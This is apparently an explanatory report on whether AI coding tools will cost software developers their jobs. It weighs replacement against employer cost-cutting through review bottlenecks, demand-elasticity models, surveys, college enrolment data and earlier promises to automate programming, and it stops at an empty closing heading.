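# AI and software jobs: fears of replacement, cost-cutting by employers, and the evidence

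## Two accounts of how AI could cost programmers their jobs

Software developers, often called programmers or software engineers, write, test and maintain computer programs. Since 2022 they have had AI tools that write code alongside them, and since 2025 they have had tools that write code in their place. With the newer tools, a developer describes a change, and the tool edits the files, runs the tests and returns the result for checking. Developers were among the first workers to adopt generative AI, and they keep unusually good records of their work, because they save every change to a program, with its date and author, in shared archives. Software is therefore a good place to study whether AI will cost people their jobs, a question people now ask about most office work.

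People who think AI will cost programmers their jobs give two accounts of how. In the replacement account, AI becomes able to do developers' work, so employers stop paying developers to do it. In the cost-cutting account, employers want to spend less on wages, and they use AI to do so, hope AI will let them do so, or use it as an excuse for cutting jobs.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for the replacement account. He notes that in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing all or nearly all the code for some engineers, and he expects that they might soon do a software engineer's whole task. He acknowledges the usual objection that machines have taken over parts of many jobs without ending them. If a machine makes widgets but someone must still load the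 raw material, loading becomes the job, and there is far more loading to do. Amodei thinks AI will break this pattern because AI companies look for what a model can't do and train the next one to do it. He also doubts that displaced workers could move to similar work, as farmers once moved to factories, because AI is improving at that work too. He forecasts that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

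Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*, reported that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, thought the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026. Christian Klein, who runs SAP, Europe's largest software company, said in June that in three or four years there might be no one developing software there. According to Human Resources Director's *All our human developers could be replaced by AI* (2026), Klein also expected SAP to need more data scientists, and product managers who can produce software by describing it to an AI tool, so having fewer developers might not mean having fewer employees. Both see the technology at close range, but neither is a neutral observer. Anthropic sells the tools, and SAP's shares had fallen 34% that year, partly because investors feared that AI could copy its products.

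The writer and activist Cory Doctorow holds the strongest form of the cost-cutting account. In *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, Doctorow (2026) called it a blind alley to worry about whether AI can do your job. On this view, your job depends on whether a salesman can persuade your boss that AI can do it. Doctorow explained the financial motive in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), saying that the AI industry promises investors that an employer who fires a worker will keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company.

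The cost-cutting account can be true even if AI tools are useful. AI may save labour, and an employer may then choose to cut its wage bill when it could have built more software with the same staff. Employers may also cut jobs now because they expect AI to do the work later. Some cut jobs to pay for AI itself. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, noted that Microsoft and Meta had said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Some also engage in AI washing, which means blaming AI for cuts that have other causes. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in February 2026 that both AI washing and real displacement were happening.

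Both accounts can be true of the same company. For example, a firm that hired too many people in 2021 might now have falling sales, and also have AI tools that let one team of six do its work with four. If the firm lays off 300 people and blames AI for all the cuts, AI has replaced two of them, and the other 298 lost their jobs because of falling sales. In both accounts, the employer wants to save on wages, since no employer replaces a worker with a machine that costs more. The accounts differ on whether the work still gets done after the people have gone.

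Whether AI has replaced the developers a company laid off can be checked, at least in principle, by what happens afterwards. If AI does their work, the company's output and the quality of its software hold up, and it has no reason to rehire them. If it does not, new features arrive late, faults build up as fewer people check the code, and managers start to rehire. HRTech Edge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reported Orgvue's finding that 32% of organisations which had cut jobs in the expectation of savings from AI later had to rehire. Orgvue sells workforce-planning software, so it has an interest in stories of bad planning, and a company that takes back some of its staff may still be managing without the rest. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of job reviews together with companies' financial reports and concluded that layoffs in the name of AI turn the remaining employees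 against the technology, which cancels the productivity gain the company expected from it.

A company with too many staff can cut some and produce as much as before without AI, so steady output after a layoff is weaker evidence for replacement than it looks. A better test is whether companies cut more jobs where AI works well. Angelo reported that the research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion and found that workforce reductions were about as common where AI brought good returns as where it brought poor ones. That fits cost-cutting better than replacement. But the executives were judging their own returns, and the survey covered all kinds of business, not just software.

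### From faster coding to fewer developers

In the replacement account, AI makes coding faster, faster coding produces more finished software, and employers employ fewer developers because each one produces more. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

AI may not make coding faster, since developers can lose more time checking and fixing its code than they saved by not writing it themselves. Even faster coding may not produce much more software, because code has to pass through other stages before anyone can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that those who adopted AI tools wrote far more code but released only somewhat more software. Economists call the share of a gain at one stage that reaches a later stage pass-through, and they call a stage that holds back the whole process a bottleneck.

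Developers may keep their jobs even if AI really does increase the amount of finished software. The Boston University economist James Bessen thinks this is what has happened so far. In *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) argued that better tools make software cheaper and better, and that customers have wanted so much more of it that companies needed extra developers. He allows that this could end if people one day have all the software they want, or if companies learn to produce it without human labour. Amodei, too, treats job cuts as a decision that managers make. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers a May 2026 press event where he said that companies can do the same with less, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which takes creativity.

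Programmers can lose their jobs even if AI has not reduced the need for them. An employer may dismiss developers because it expects AI to speed up coding, or because it needs cash. A fall in developers' employment therefore does not prove that AI does their work. Even if AI does speed up coding, something else may have caused the fall.

### The stages of software production

Work on a program usually starts when a customer reports a fault or a manager asks for a new feature. On GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where a large share of the world's developers store their code, the team writes up the request as an "issue", discusses what the program should do, and assigns the issue to someone.

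A developer makes a separate copy of the code, called a branch, and works there without disturbing anyone else. The developer saves each set of related changes, with a short description, as a commit, which the team can later reverse if it turns out to be a mistake. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main program. In code review, other developers read the code, ask for corrections and eventually merge it. From time to time the team gives users a numbered version of the program, called a release.

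In a large company, code moves slowly from pull request to release because a careless change can, for example, take a bank's website down or let an intruder in. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes a process in which colleagues must review the code, automated tests must confirm that it works with existing systems, security software must scan it, and someone must approve it.

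Writing the code is thus one stage among many, and a tool that speeds it up sends more work to the people at the later stages. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI, and found that AI produced code faster than people could review it. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering on Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk reported by O'Reilly that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, extend the argument to knowledge work in general, which they divide into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses the execution, while the other two parts resist automation however capable the models become. Amodei would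 reply that the next model will fill this gap too, and much of the disagreement over developers' future is about whether that is right.

### Three generations of tools

GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines as developers typed, and developers accepted or ignored the suggestions. Chat windows, where developers could ask what a piece of code did or why it failed, followed in 2023.

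Coding agents changed the division of labour. An interactive agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor in their usual mode, takes an instruction, finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer watches and approves. These tools spread from early 2025. Autonomous agents followed soon after, including one GitHub introduced in May 2025. A developer can assign it an issue as they would a colleague, and it works on a remote computer and returns a pull request. The distinction has since become less clear, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way.

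Demirer and colleagues classify the tools by the stages of production they affect. Autocomplete speeds up only the typing. Interactive agents also edit whole files and help prepare commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents produce the commits and pull requests themselves, though people still review them. In this scheme, people decide which projects to start and when to issue a release.

Programmers adopted coding agents quickly. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and found them in between 22% and 29% of projects by February 2026. Most of the growth came between March and October 2025. Large companies moved later. Raymond and Dillon note that Claude Code and Cursor launched their enterprise versions only in August and October 2025. Studies of big employers that use data ending in mid-2025 therefore mostly cover autocomplete and chat, and their results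 may not carry over to agents.

The agents of late 2026 are much stronger than those of a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put that length at about five hours of software work for Anthropic's best model at the start of the year and about twelve hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. The second figure was rough, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the model. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on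 Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), models kept improving fast on work that a computer can check, such as coding, and did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *We are all Product Engineers now* (2026), the blogger Seldo sees a similar split within software, with agents very good at writing code and mediocre at reviewing, testing and deploying it, but expects the weakness to be temporary.

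### How researchers measure the effect on work and jobs

Developers and companies that adopt a new tool early tend to be unusual. Raymond and Dillon found that the firms that bought Copilot early were already hiring more people before it existed. Simply comparing users with non-users would attribute such existing differences to the tool, so researchers use three main designs to avoid this problem.

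In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who may use the tool, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. Researchers can do this with developers but rarely with whole companies, because companies will not let chance decide what they buy.

A matched before-and-after comparison pairs each person who adopts the tool with a similar person who does not, and compares how the two change. Demirer and colleagues drew each partner from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. Matching cannot fully account for developers who install a new tool because a busy project is about to start.

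Staggered difference-in-differences compares companies that adopt at different times. Researchers take the change at early adopters and subtract the change over the same months at companies that have yet to adopt, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. At firms in Raymond and Dillon's data that never adopted Copilot, the monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024, so researchers who only compared adopters before and after would have attributed a wider hiring slump to AI. To be more confident that early and late firms were alike, Raymond and Dillon sorted them by the date of their regular contract review with GitHub, which the firms had set before Copilot existed. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than a firm still awaiting its review.

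It also matters whether researchers count layoffs or reduced hiring. When a company reduces hiring, it leaves a post empty after its holder quits, or never creates the post, and the loss falls on people who were never on the payroll, many of them young. Layoffs at large companies produce headlines and often legal notices, while unfilled posts leave little record. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect AI to affect jobs mainly through hiring: firing people requires severance pay, hurts morale, and loses the knowledge of the company's systems that makes AI useful there.

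Early evidence from big employers supports their view. Raymond and Dillon, one of whom works for GitHub's owner, Microsoft, estimate that a year after the review, Copilot had cut technical hiring by 29% at firms that adopted it because of the review's timing. That is a fall from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39, at firms averaging 8,000 employees. Departures did not rise, so the effect would not have shown up in layoffs, and total technical headcount barely changed.

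## What economic theory predicts when coding gets cheaper

When a tool makes coding cheaper, an employer needs fewer hours of a developer's time for each program, but it may also want more programs. Economists have argued about this trade-off since the Industrial Revolution, and their models do not settle whether jobs will grow or shrink. In software, the outcome depends mainly on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper, and how much of the work AI leaves to people.

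### Tasks taken over and tasks created

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. When a machine takes over some tasks, it displaces the people who did them. If the machine does those tasks more cheaply, the product's price can fall, customers buy more of it, and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which increases demand for workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded from US industry data that employment growth had slowed over the previous three decades because displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks appeared and productivity grew more slowly.

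AI is taking over the writing of code, and cheaper code makes it worth starting projects that need people to plan and check them. Coding agents have also created new tasks. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a summary of a retreat for senior technologists, describes one of them, "harness engineering", which means building the guardrails, instructions and feedback loops around a coding agent.

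Acemoglu and Restrepo think workers have more to fear from "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money, than from brilliant ones. Suppose that developers' pay is the whole cost of a program, that routine coding makes up 30% of it, and that AI takes over all the routine coding. Suppose also that customers are so sensitive to price that halving it would quadruple sales. If AI does the coding for a tenth of what developers cost, the program becomes 27% cheaper, sales rise by 88%, and the company needs 31% more developers than before. If AI does it for 95% of what developers cost, the program becomes only 1.5% cheaper, sales rise by 3%, and the company needs 28% fewer developers.

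An employer may adopt a so-so tool even when the economy as a whole loses by it. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, warn that companies may automate too fast, possibly at the expense of other technologies that would raise productivity more. One reason is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a developer earns $150,000 and her next-best job would pay $100,000. If AI can do her work for $140,000, the employer saves $10,000 a year. But the economy now spends $140,000 on work she could have done while giving up only $100,000 of work elsewhere.

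### How much more software customers want

The balance between displacement and demand fits into one formula if AI multiplies the amount of finished software each developer produces by A. If pay is unchanged and is the only cost, each unit of software costs 1/A as much to make. If competition lowers prices by the same proportion, sales rise by a factor of A^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%. Since each developer produces A times as much, the number of developers needed is multiplied by A^e/A, or A^(e−1).

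Suppose each developer produces 25% more, so the price of software falls by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5, the quantity sold rises by only 12%, and headcount falls by about 11%. If e is 1, the quantity sold rises by 25% and headcount stays the same. If e is 2, the quantity sold rises by 56% and headcount by 25%. So higher productivity increases developer employment when e is above 1 and reduces it when e is below 1.

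This assumes that companies pass the whole saving on to customers. A company with little competition can keep its price unchanged. It then sells no more than before and needs 20% fewer developers, however responsive demand is to price. If it cuts its price by about 11% when its costs fall by 20%, keeping the same number of developers in work requires demand to be twice as responsive as it would need to be if the whole saving were passed on.

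| Change in price when A = 1.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20%, in step with costs | −11% | 0% | +25% |
| Falls by about 11% | −15% | −11% | 0% |
| Does not fall | −20% | −20% | −20% |

The headcount changes in the table would be the same if the 25% gain came from a tool other than AI. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, expects competition to cause the price of most software to collapse as AI spreads, which would put companies closer to the top row. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that most software engineers work for companies outside the software industry, on programs for the company's own use. A bank does not sell its internal systems, but its managers approve more projects when each one costs less, so the formula can still apply with project cost in place of price. The bank might also decide that it has enough software and keep the savings.

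Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei discussed this possibility in May, calling it the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think software is a good candidate for this effect. They argue that farming lost most of its workers to machines because people can only eat so much, whereas the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and a modern car runs on about a hundred million lines of code. Seldo assumes that demand for software has no upper limit, and gives the example of websites for dentists, schools and government departments, which are bad because better ones cost too much.

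These are reasons to think that demand is large, but the formula depends on how fast demand grows as prices fall, which neither essay measures. The elasticity probably also differs between kinds of software. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumer apps compete for people's limited attention, while companies still have many processes they could hand over to software. The elasticity could also fall over time, as Bessen allows, once people have most of the software they want.

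### When people still have to check the code

The factor A in the headcount formula is the gain in finished software, and so far AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. To model how code becomes finished software, Demirer and colleagues treat the stages of production as layers. Each layer combines the output of the layer below with further effort, such as reviewing code or deciding how the parts should fit together. AI can speed up a layer's work, or do that work itself and leave a person to check the result.

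If AI multiplies the output of one layer by A and people put in the same effort at the next layer as before, the next layer's output changes by a factor of

Y = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ (between 0 and 1) is how heavily the next layer depends on the output of the layer below, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, extra code is useless without extra review, just as extra flour is useless without extra eggs when baking a cake. When σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a shortage of review. Demirer and colleagues estimate from GitHub records that σ is 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for missing review.

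With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If we set θ at 0.5, purely for illustration, the formula becomes

Y = [0.5·A^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3).

If AI doubles the amount of code, A^(−3) is one eighth, the bracket equals 0.5625, and Y is 1.21, a gain of 21%. If AI produces unlimited code, the first term vanishes and Y is 1.26. Going from double to unlimited code therefore adds only about five percentage points. With σ at 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and further increases would keep raising it without limit.

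The 26% ceiling depends on θ, and would be 71% if θ were 0.8. But code usually passes through several layers, and each one reduces the gain. With θ at 0.5 throughout, a doubling of code would become a 21% gain after one layer, 9% after two and 4% after three. A tool that helps at a late stage can therefore be worth more than a better tool that helps at an early one. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, the gain from autocomplete passes through five layers before reaching a release, compared with two for an autonomous agent that produces whole pull requests.

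The bottleneck limits both how many jobs AI could destroy and how many it could create. If AI doubled finished software per developer, headcount would fall by 29% with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5 and would double with an elasticity of 2. If AI doubled only the code each developer wrote, and finished software per developer rose by 21%, headcount would fall by 9% with the lower elasticity and rise by 21% with the higher one.

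The formula doesn't account for developers using time saved on coding to review more code, which would ease the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this, but they hold people's effort at later stages fixed because the mathematics has no neat solution otherwise. A cruder calculation, based on Amdahl's law from computer design, does allow for it. Under that law, speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part used to take. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. If coding took no time and developers spread the freed hours over the rest of their work, they would produce about 10% more at the low end and about 2.5 times as much at the high end.

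Both calculations fail if AI also takes over the review and the decisions. Suppose AI makes people B times as productive at the later layer. The formula becomes

Y = [0.5·A^(−3) + 0.5·B^(−3)]^(−1/3).

With unlimited code and B at 2, Y is 2.52, so a tool that doubles the speed of review also doubles the ceiling on output. If AI's work needs no human checking at any layer, output has no ceiling and no longer depends on the number of developers. The headcount formula no longer applies either, because a company could meet any extra demand by buying more computing power.

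### Whether AI can take over deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor think people will remain essential at both ends of what they call the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". They base this on what software engineers say resists automation, because surveys of how developers spend their time list activities such as meetings and debugging but don't show why AI couldn't do them. They found that engineers must decide and specify what to build, verify the result and answer for it, and understand the code and the business well enough to do both.

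They argue that AI will make more and more decisions, but that people will be needed to decide as much as before. Once every company can hand a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any company an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. They also argue that AI is too unreliable for a team to deliver important software that the team has not tested and understood. Even if AI became reliable, they add, laws and professional norms could still require people to be accountable. Engineers would then be somewhat like crane operators, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting.

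Other writers on software engineering support parts of this. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, regards instructing an AI tool as a form of requirements engineering, the work of establishing exactly what a program should do, and calls that one of the field's toughest disciplines. Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, argue that software engineering is more than programming. They distinguish programmers, who mainly write code towards goals someone else has set, from engineers, who are responsible for a system's design and quality. By their definition, AI could take over programming and leave much of engineering in place.

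Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will remain essential, fewer of them may be needed. A crane needs an operator, but it replaced the labourers who used to carry the load. Similarly, the law could require someone to answer for a program without requiring a team of ten. Their case for jobs therefore also depends on demand growing quickly, and they acknowledge that today's engineers may not fill the new roles.

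The opposing view is that the two outer layers can also be automated, but will take longer. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, agree that developers will at first move towards planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams. They attribute the delay to how AI models learn. A model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a grade, and a computer can easily grade whether a pull request passes a set of tests. It is much harder to grade whether a model understood a customer who was unsure what they wanted, or whether its code will still be easy to change in three years. Erdil and colleagues expect richer training environments to solve this eventually. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so they have a commercial interest in this prediction. They also think that full automation may come surprisingly late, after AI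 has taken over many other office jobs.

Amodei is more confident about the timing. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he expected AI to write software from start to finish within one or two years. He described several stages that people tend to confuse. AI might write 90% of the code, then all of it, then do 90% of engineers' tasks, then all of today's tasks, and even then people could find higher-level work managing the AI. He placed a 90% fall in demand for software engineers after these stages, and he expects that too. He was a little less certain about tasks whose results are hard to verify, but he said that models already carry over skills to them from verifiable tasks. He estimated that coding models were then speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier, which shows that AI could write most of the code and still be far from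 doing most of the work.

Some developers expect AI to take over delivering software but not deciding what to build. Ball (2026), in *What I believe about the future of software development*, predicts that human code review will end because people will no longer find faults in a model's code in any reasonable time, and that most remaining bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing. Seldo agrees and expects people to keep the job of finding out what users want. To make this possible, Meyer proposes writing an exact mathematical specification and having a computer prove that the program satisfies it. This would remove much of the need to read code, but someone would still have to get the specification right. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, goes further, saying that engineers still need to know the underlying principles but that this won't matter in a year or two, according to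 a February article in Fortune (2026).

If the only work left for people is making decisions, those decisions become the bottleneck. A company would still need enough people to choose and specify its products, and the number of developers would depend on how many of them could do that work. Ball thinks engineers who merely pass requests to an agent and report back will have little value.

### Why a firm may cut jobs before AI works

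In the models described so far, employers cut jobs only after a tool has made the work cheaper, but in practice a firm can have reasons to cut earlier.

Some firms cut because they expect savings. Recruiting and training a developer takes time to pay off, so a company that thinks it will need fewer developers in two years has reason to stop hiring now. It has less reason to fire people because, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, enough of them will leave on their own to bring the same reduction within a few years. The company may also be wrong about the future. Participants at the Thoughtworks retreat warned that boards and chief executives were making large bets based on vendors' demonstrations and their own use of AI to write reports. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has made a similar point, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a chief executive can build a quick prototype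 with AI and never see the 90% of the work that turns it into a product.

Cuts can also be a message to investors. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is laying people off because sales are weak or because it has become more efficient, and the second explanation is better for the share price. A company with weak sales therefore has a reason to credit AI for its layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor think this "AI washing" explains several well-publicised layoffs. Economists who study signalling would expect investors to learn to ignore such claims, since a signal is only informative if it is hard to fake, and any company can mention AI in a press release. Until investors do, a chief executive whose rivals are all announcing cuts may look slow for not making any.

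A company may also need the money for AI itself, as Microsoft and Meta said they did. Payroll is one of the few large costs that a software company can reduce quickly, and cutting it makes financial sense even if AI never does any of the lost employees' work. Such cuts should occur at companies that build data centres or sell AI, and in any department, while cuts made because a company expects AI to save money should fall on the jobs that AI is supposed to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the cuts at companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, as ordinary restructuring, in which a company moves staff from older products to a fast-growing one.

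The threat of replacement can also lower pay even if no one is replaced. Suppose a developer produces $200,000 a year for an employer and could earn $100,000 elsewhere. If the company would get nothing without the developer, the two have $100,000 to divide, and an equal split gives a salary of $150,000. Now suppose an AI tool, net of its cost, would give the company $40,000 of value in the developer's absence. Only $60,000 is left to divide, and an equal split gives a salary of $130,000. The developer loses $20,000 a year even though the company hasn't bought the tool. This pay cut depends on both sides believing the tool would work, which is easier to believe after a round of layoffs blamed on AI.

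In his 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Harry Braverman, an American metalworker who became a writer and publisher, built on an observation by the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage observed that an employer who has one skilled person do a whole job pays the skilled rate even for the easy parts, while an employer who divides the job can pay the lowest available rate for each part. Braverman argued that managers therefore give the planning to a few people and the execution to lower-paid workers. In his view this also gives managers control, because workers who carry out instructions know less about the whole job and are easier to replace.

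A company can save money by giving routine work to lower-paid staff, even if no one works faster. If ten developers each earn $150,000 and spend half their time on routine work, the company can keep five of them for the harder work and hire five people at $60,000 for the rest. The wage bill falls from $1.5 million to $1.05 million, with the same headcount and output. An AI tool lets the company give the routine work to software instead of the five cheaper workers, so the cost-cutting and replacement accounts overlap here.

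Braverman applied the argument to computing, where companies had divided early data-processing work among systems analysts, programmers and machine operators. Later developments only partly support his view. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted programmers, who mostly write code to other people's designs, separately from software engineers for over two decades. Programmers earn much less, and their numbers have shrunk. But the number of software engineers has grown, so the division of labour did not cheapen the occupation as a whole. Critics also objected that Braverman gave too little weight to workers' resistance and to the new skills that technology requires.

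### Earlier promises to do without programmers

People have predicted the end of programming almost since it began. In 1954, the IBM team developing FORTRAN, which let scientists write formulas instead of machine instructions, said it should virtually eliminate coding and debugging. COBOL, designed in 1959 with backing from the US Defense Department, used English words so that managers could read programs, and some hoped managers would write them too. IBM developed SQL in the 1970s with a similar promise, that people who were not programmers could query databases themselves.

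In the 1980s, companies promised to automate programming with application generators, which asked users what they wanted and produced the program. A British company sold one in 1981 called The Last One, because supposedly nobody would need to write another program after it. The following year, the consultant James Martin published *Application Development Without Programmers*. He argued that the number of computers was growing so fast that there would never be enough programmers for them, so other people would have to do the work.

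Application generators did not eliminate programmers, and many of their users were programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a failure of democratisation, the idea that better tools would let everyone make their own software. They argue that the difficulty was always in making good decisions and answering for them, not in learning the grammar of a programming language. Spreadsheets were a large exception. They spread from 1979 and let accountants and managers do many calculations that would once have needed a programmer. Even so, US programmer employment grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions today, as one would expect if demand for software grew faster than productivity.

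Erdil and colleagues use the same history. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, now produce nearly all machine code, and ready-made libraries let a web developer do in a few lines what took a lot of custom code in 2000. Employment still grew over those 25 years. They accept this as a guide to the short term but expect full automation eventually.

There are two reasons to be careful with the precedent. First, computers became much cheaper and more powerful over the same decades, so demand for software would have grown a lot even if programming had never got easier. The growth in jobs therefore doesn't show how much of the extra demand came from cheaper programming, which is what the elasticity in the headcount formula measures. Second, none of the earlier tools could review its own work or suggest what to build next. FORTRAN and The Last One made writing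 code cheaper but left people to decide what to build and to deliver it. Their history is good evidence about what happens while those tasks remain a bottleneck, but weak evidence about what happens if AI removes it.

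## Surveys and forecasts: what workers fear and what executives say

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 4,446 US adults between 13 and 18 August 2025. Lange and Alper reported for Reuters that 71% were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently". According to HCAMag's *AI sparks job loss concerns in US, poll shows*, 28% were not concerned. US unemployment was 4.2% in July, so most of these people were worrying about future job losses.

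The question was about people in general, so respondents could be concerned and still feel safe in their own jobs. They could also be concerned about an outcome they thought unlikely. Figures for employees are lower, but the consultancy Mercer reports that employee concern about losing jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. The 2026 survey reached about 12,000 executives, HR leaders, investors and employees, according to REBA's *Mercer report*. Mercer sells advice on managing staff, so it has an interest in finding that they are anxious. It had the same interest in 2024, so this does not explain the rise.

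Pew Research Center (2026) reported in August that young Americans were growing warier of AI and worried that it would take jobs. Adults under 30 were the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves. They would also be hurt most if AI reduced hiring more than it caused layoffs.

### What developers think

People close to programming seemed less worried in 2024 and 2025. *A look back before we look forward* (2026) compares the annual surveys from those years by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Among people learning to code, 15.0% were concerned in each year about AI replacing jobs, while the share who were not concerned rose from 57.9% to 63.6%. However, only 31% of respondents used a coding agent in 2025, compared with 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026.

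In a 2026 survey of web developers, summarised by CyberMaterial, 64% felt more productive with AI, and respondents ranked job displacement as the top AI risk. The two answers are compatible, although CyberMaterial calls them contradictory. A developer who finishes work sooner has good reason to wonder how many developers the company needs.

The newest large survey, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Its headline results are about job satisfaction rather than job loss. A third of respondents were not happy at work, 22% were happy and the rest were in between. 62% had a favourable view of using AI tools.

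According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of developers use AI to generate code in areas they already know and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Almost half trust its output only when they can easily verify it, and 7% trust it with important work decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since developers are keeping decisions and delivery for themselves, but it does not show that AI would do those parts badly.

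The share of Stack Overflow's survey respondents working in a one-person organisation rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents are helping developers set up on their own, and layoffs could have the same effect. But the share who called themselves freelancers, contractors or self-employed hardly changed, so part of the rise may come from how people answered the question about company size.

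Comparisons between years are generally shaky. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its website, blog and email list, so the site's frequent users are more likely to take part. In 2026, Stack Overflow also stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession. It says that trust in AI output rose from 31% to 87%, but the 2026 figure includes people who trust AI "for low-risk work tasks only", whereas the 2025 question asked how much people trusted it and offered a neutral answer.

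### Fewer students choose computing

Students' enrolment choices are stronger evidence of what they expect than answers to a poll. In fall 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at US four-year colleges and 12.3% at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment in the field fell 10.4%. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, and health programmes at four-year colleges grew 6.2%, so students were avoiding computing rather than college. The figures are preliminary, with final ones due in January.

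This was the second year of decline. The Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reported that the number of computing undergraduates at four-year colleges had already fallen by 8.1%, from 659,700 to 606,100. It also described a study of course records from 1,019 colleges, in which Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, found that enrolment in computer science courses fell in 2025–26 for the first time in about twenty years. The study did not establish that AI was the cause.

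Part of the fall may be a correction after a boom. MarketWatch (2026) reported that the University of Tennessee in Knoxville had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025. The boom also produced more graduates than employers wanted. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%, and attributed it partly to the huge numbers who had enrolled. They described a Tulane University student who sent hundreds of applications, most of which employers ignored.

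A student who hears such stories might avoid computing without having any view on AI. Computing enrolment also fell for years after the dot-com crash of 2000, when fear of AI was not a factor. Students now hear about AI and the weak job market together, so enrolment figures cannot separate their effects. If the decline lasts, fewer computing students will graduate around 2030, and the number of young developers in work could then fall even if employers wanted more of them.

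### What executives have done and plan to do

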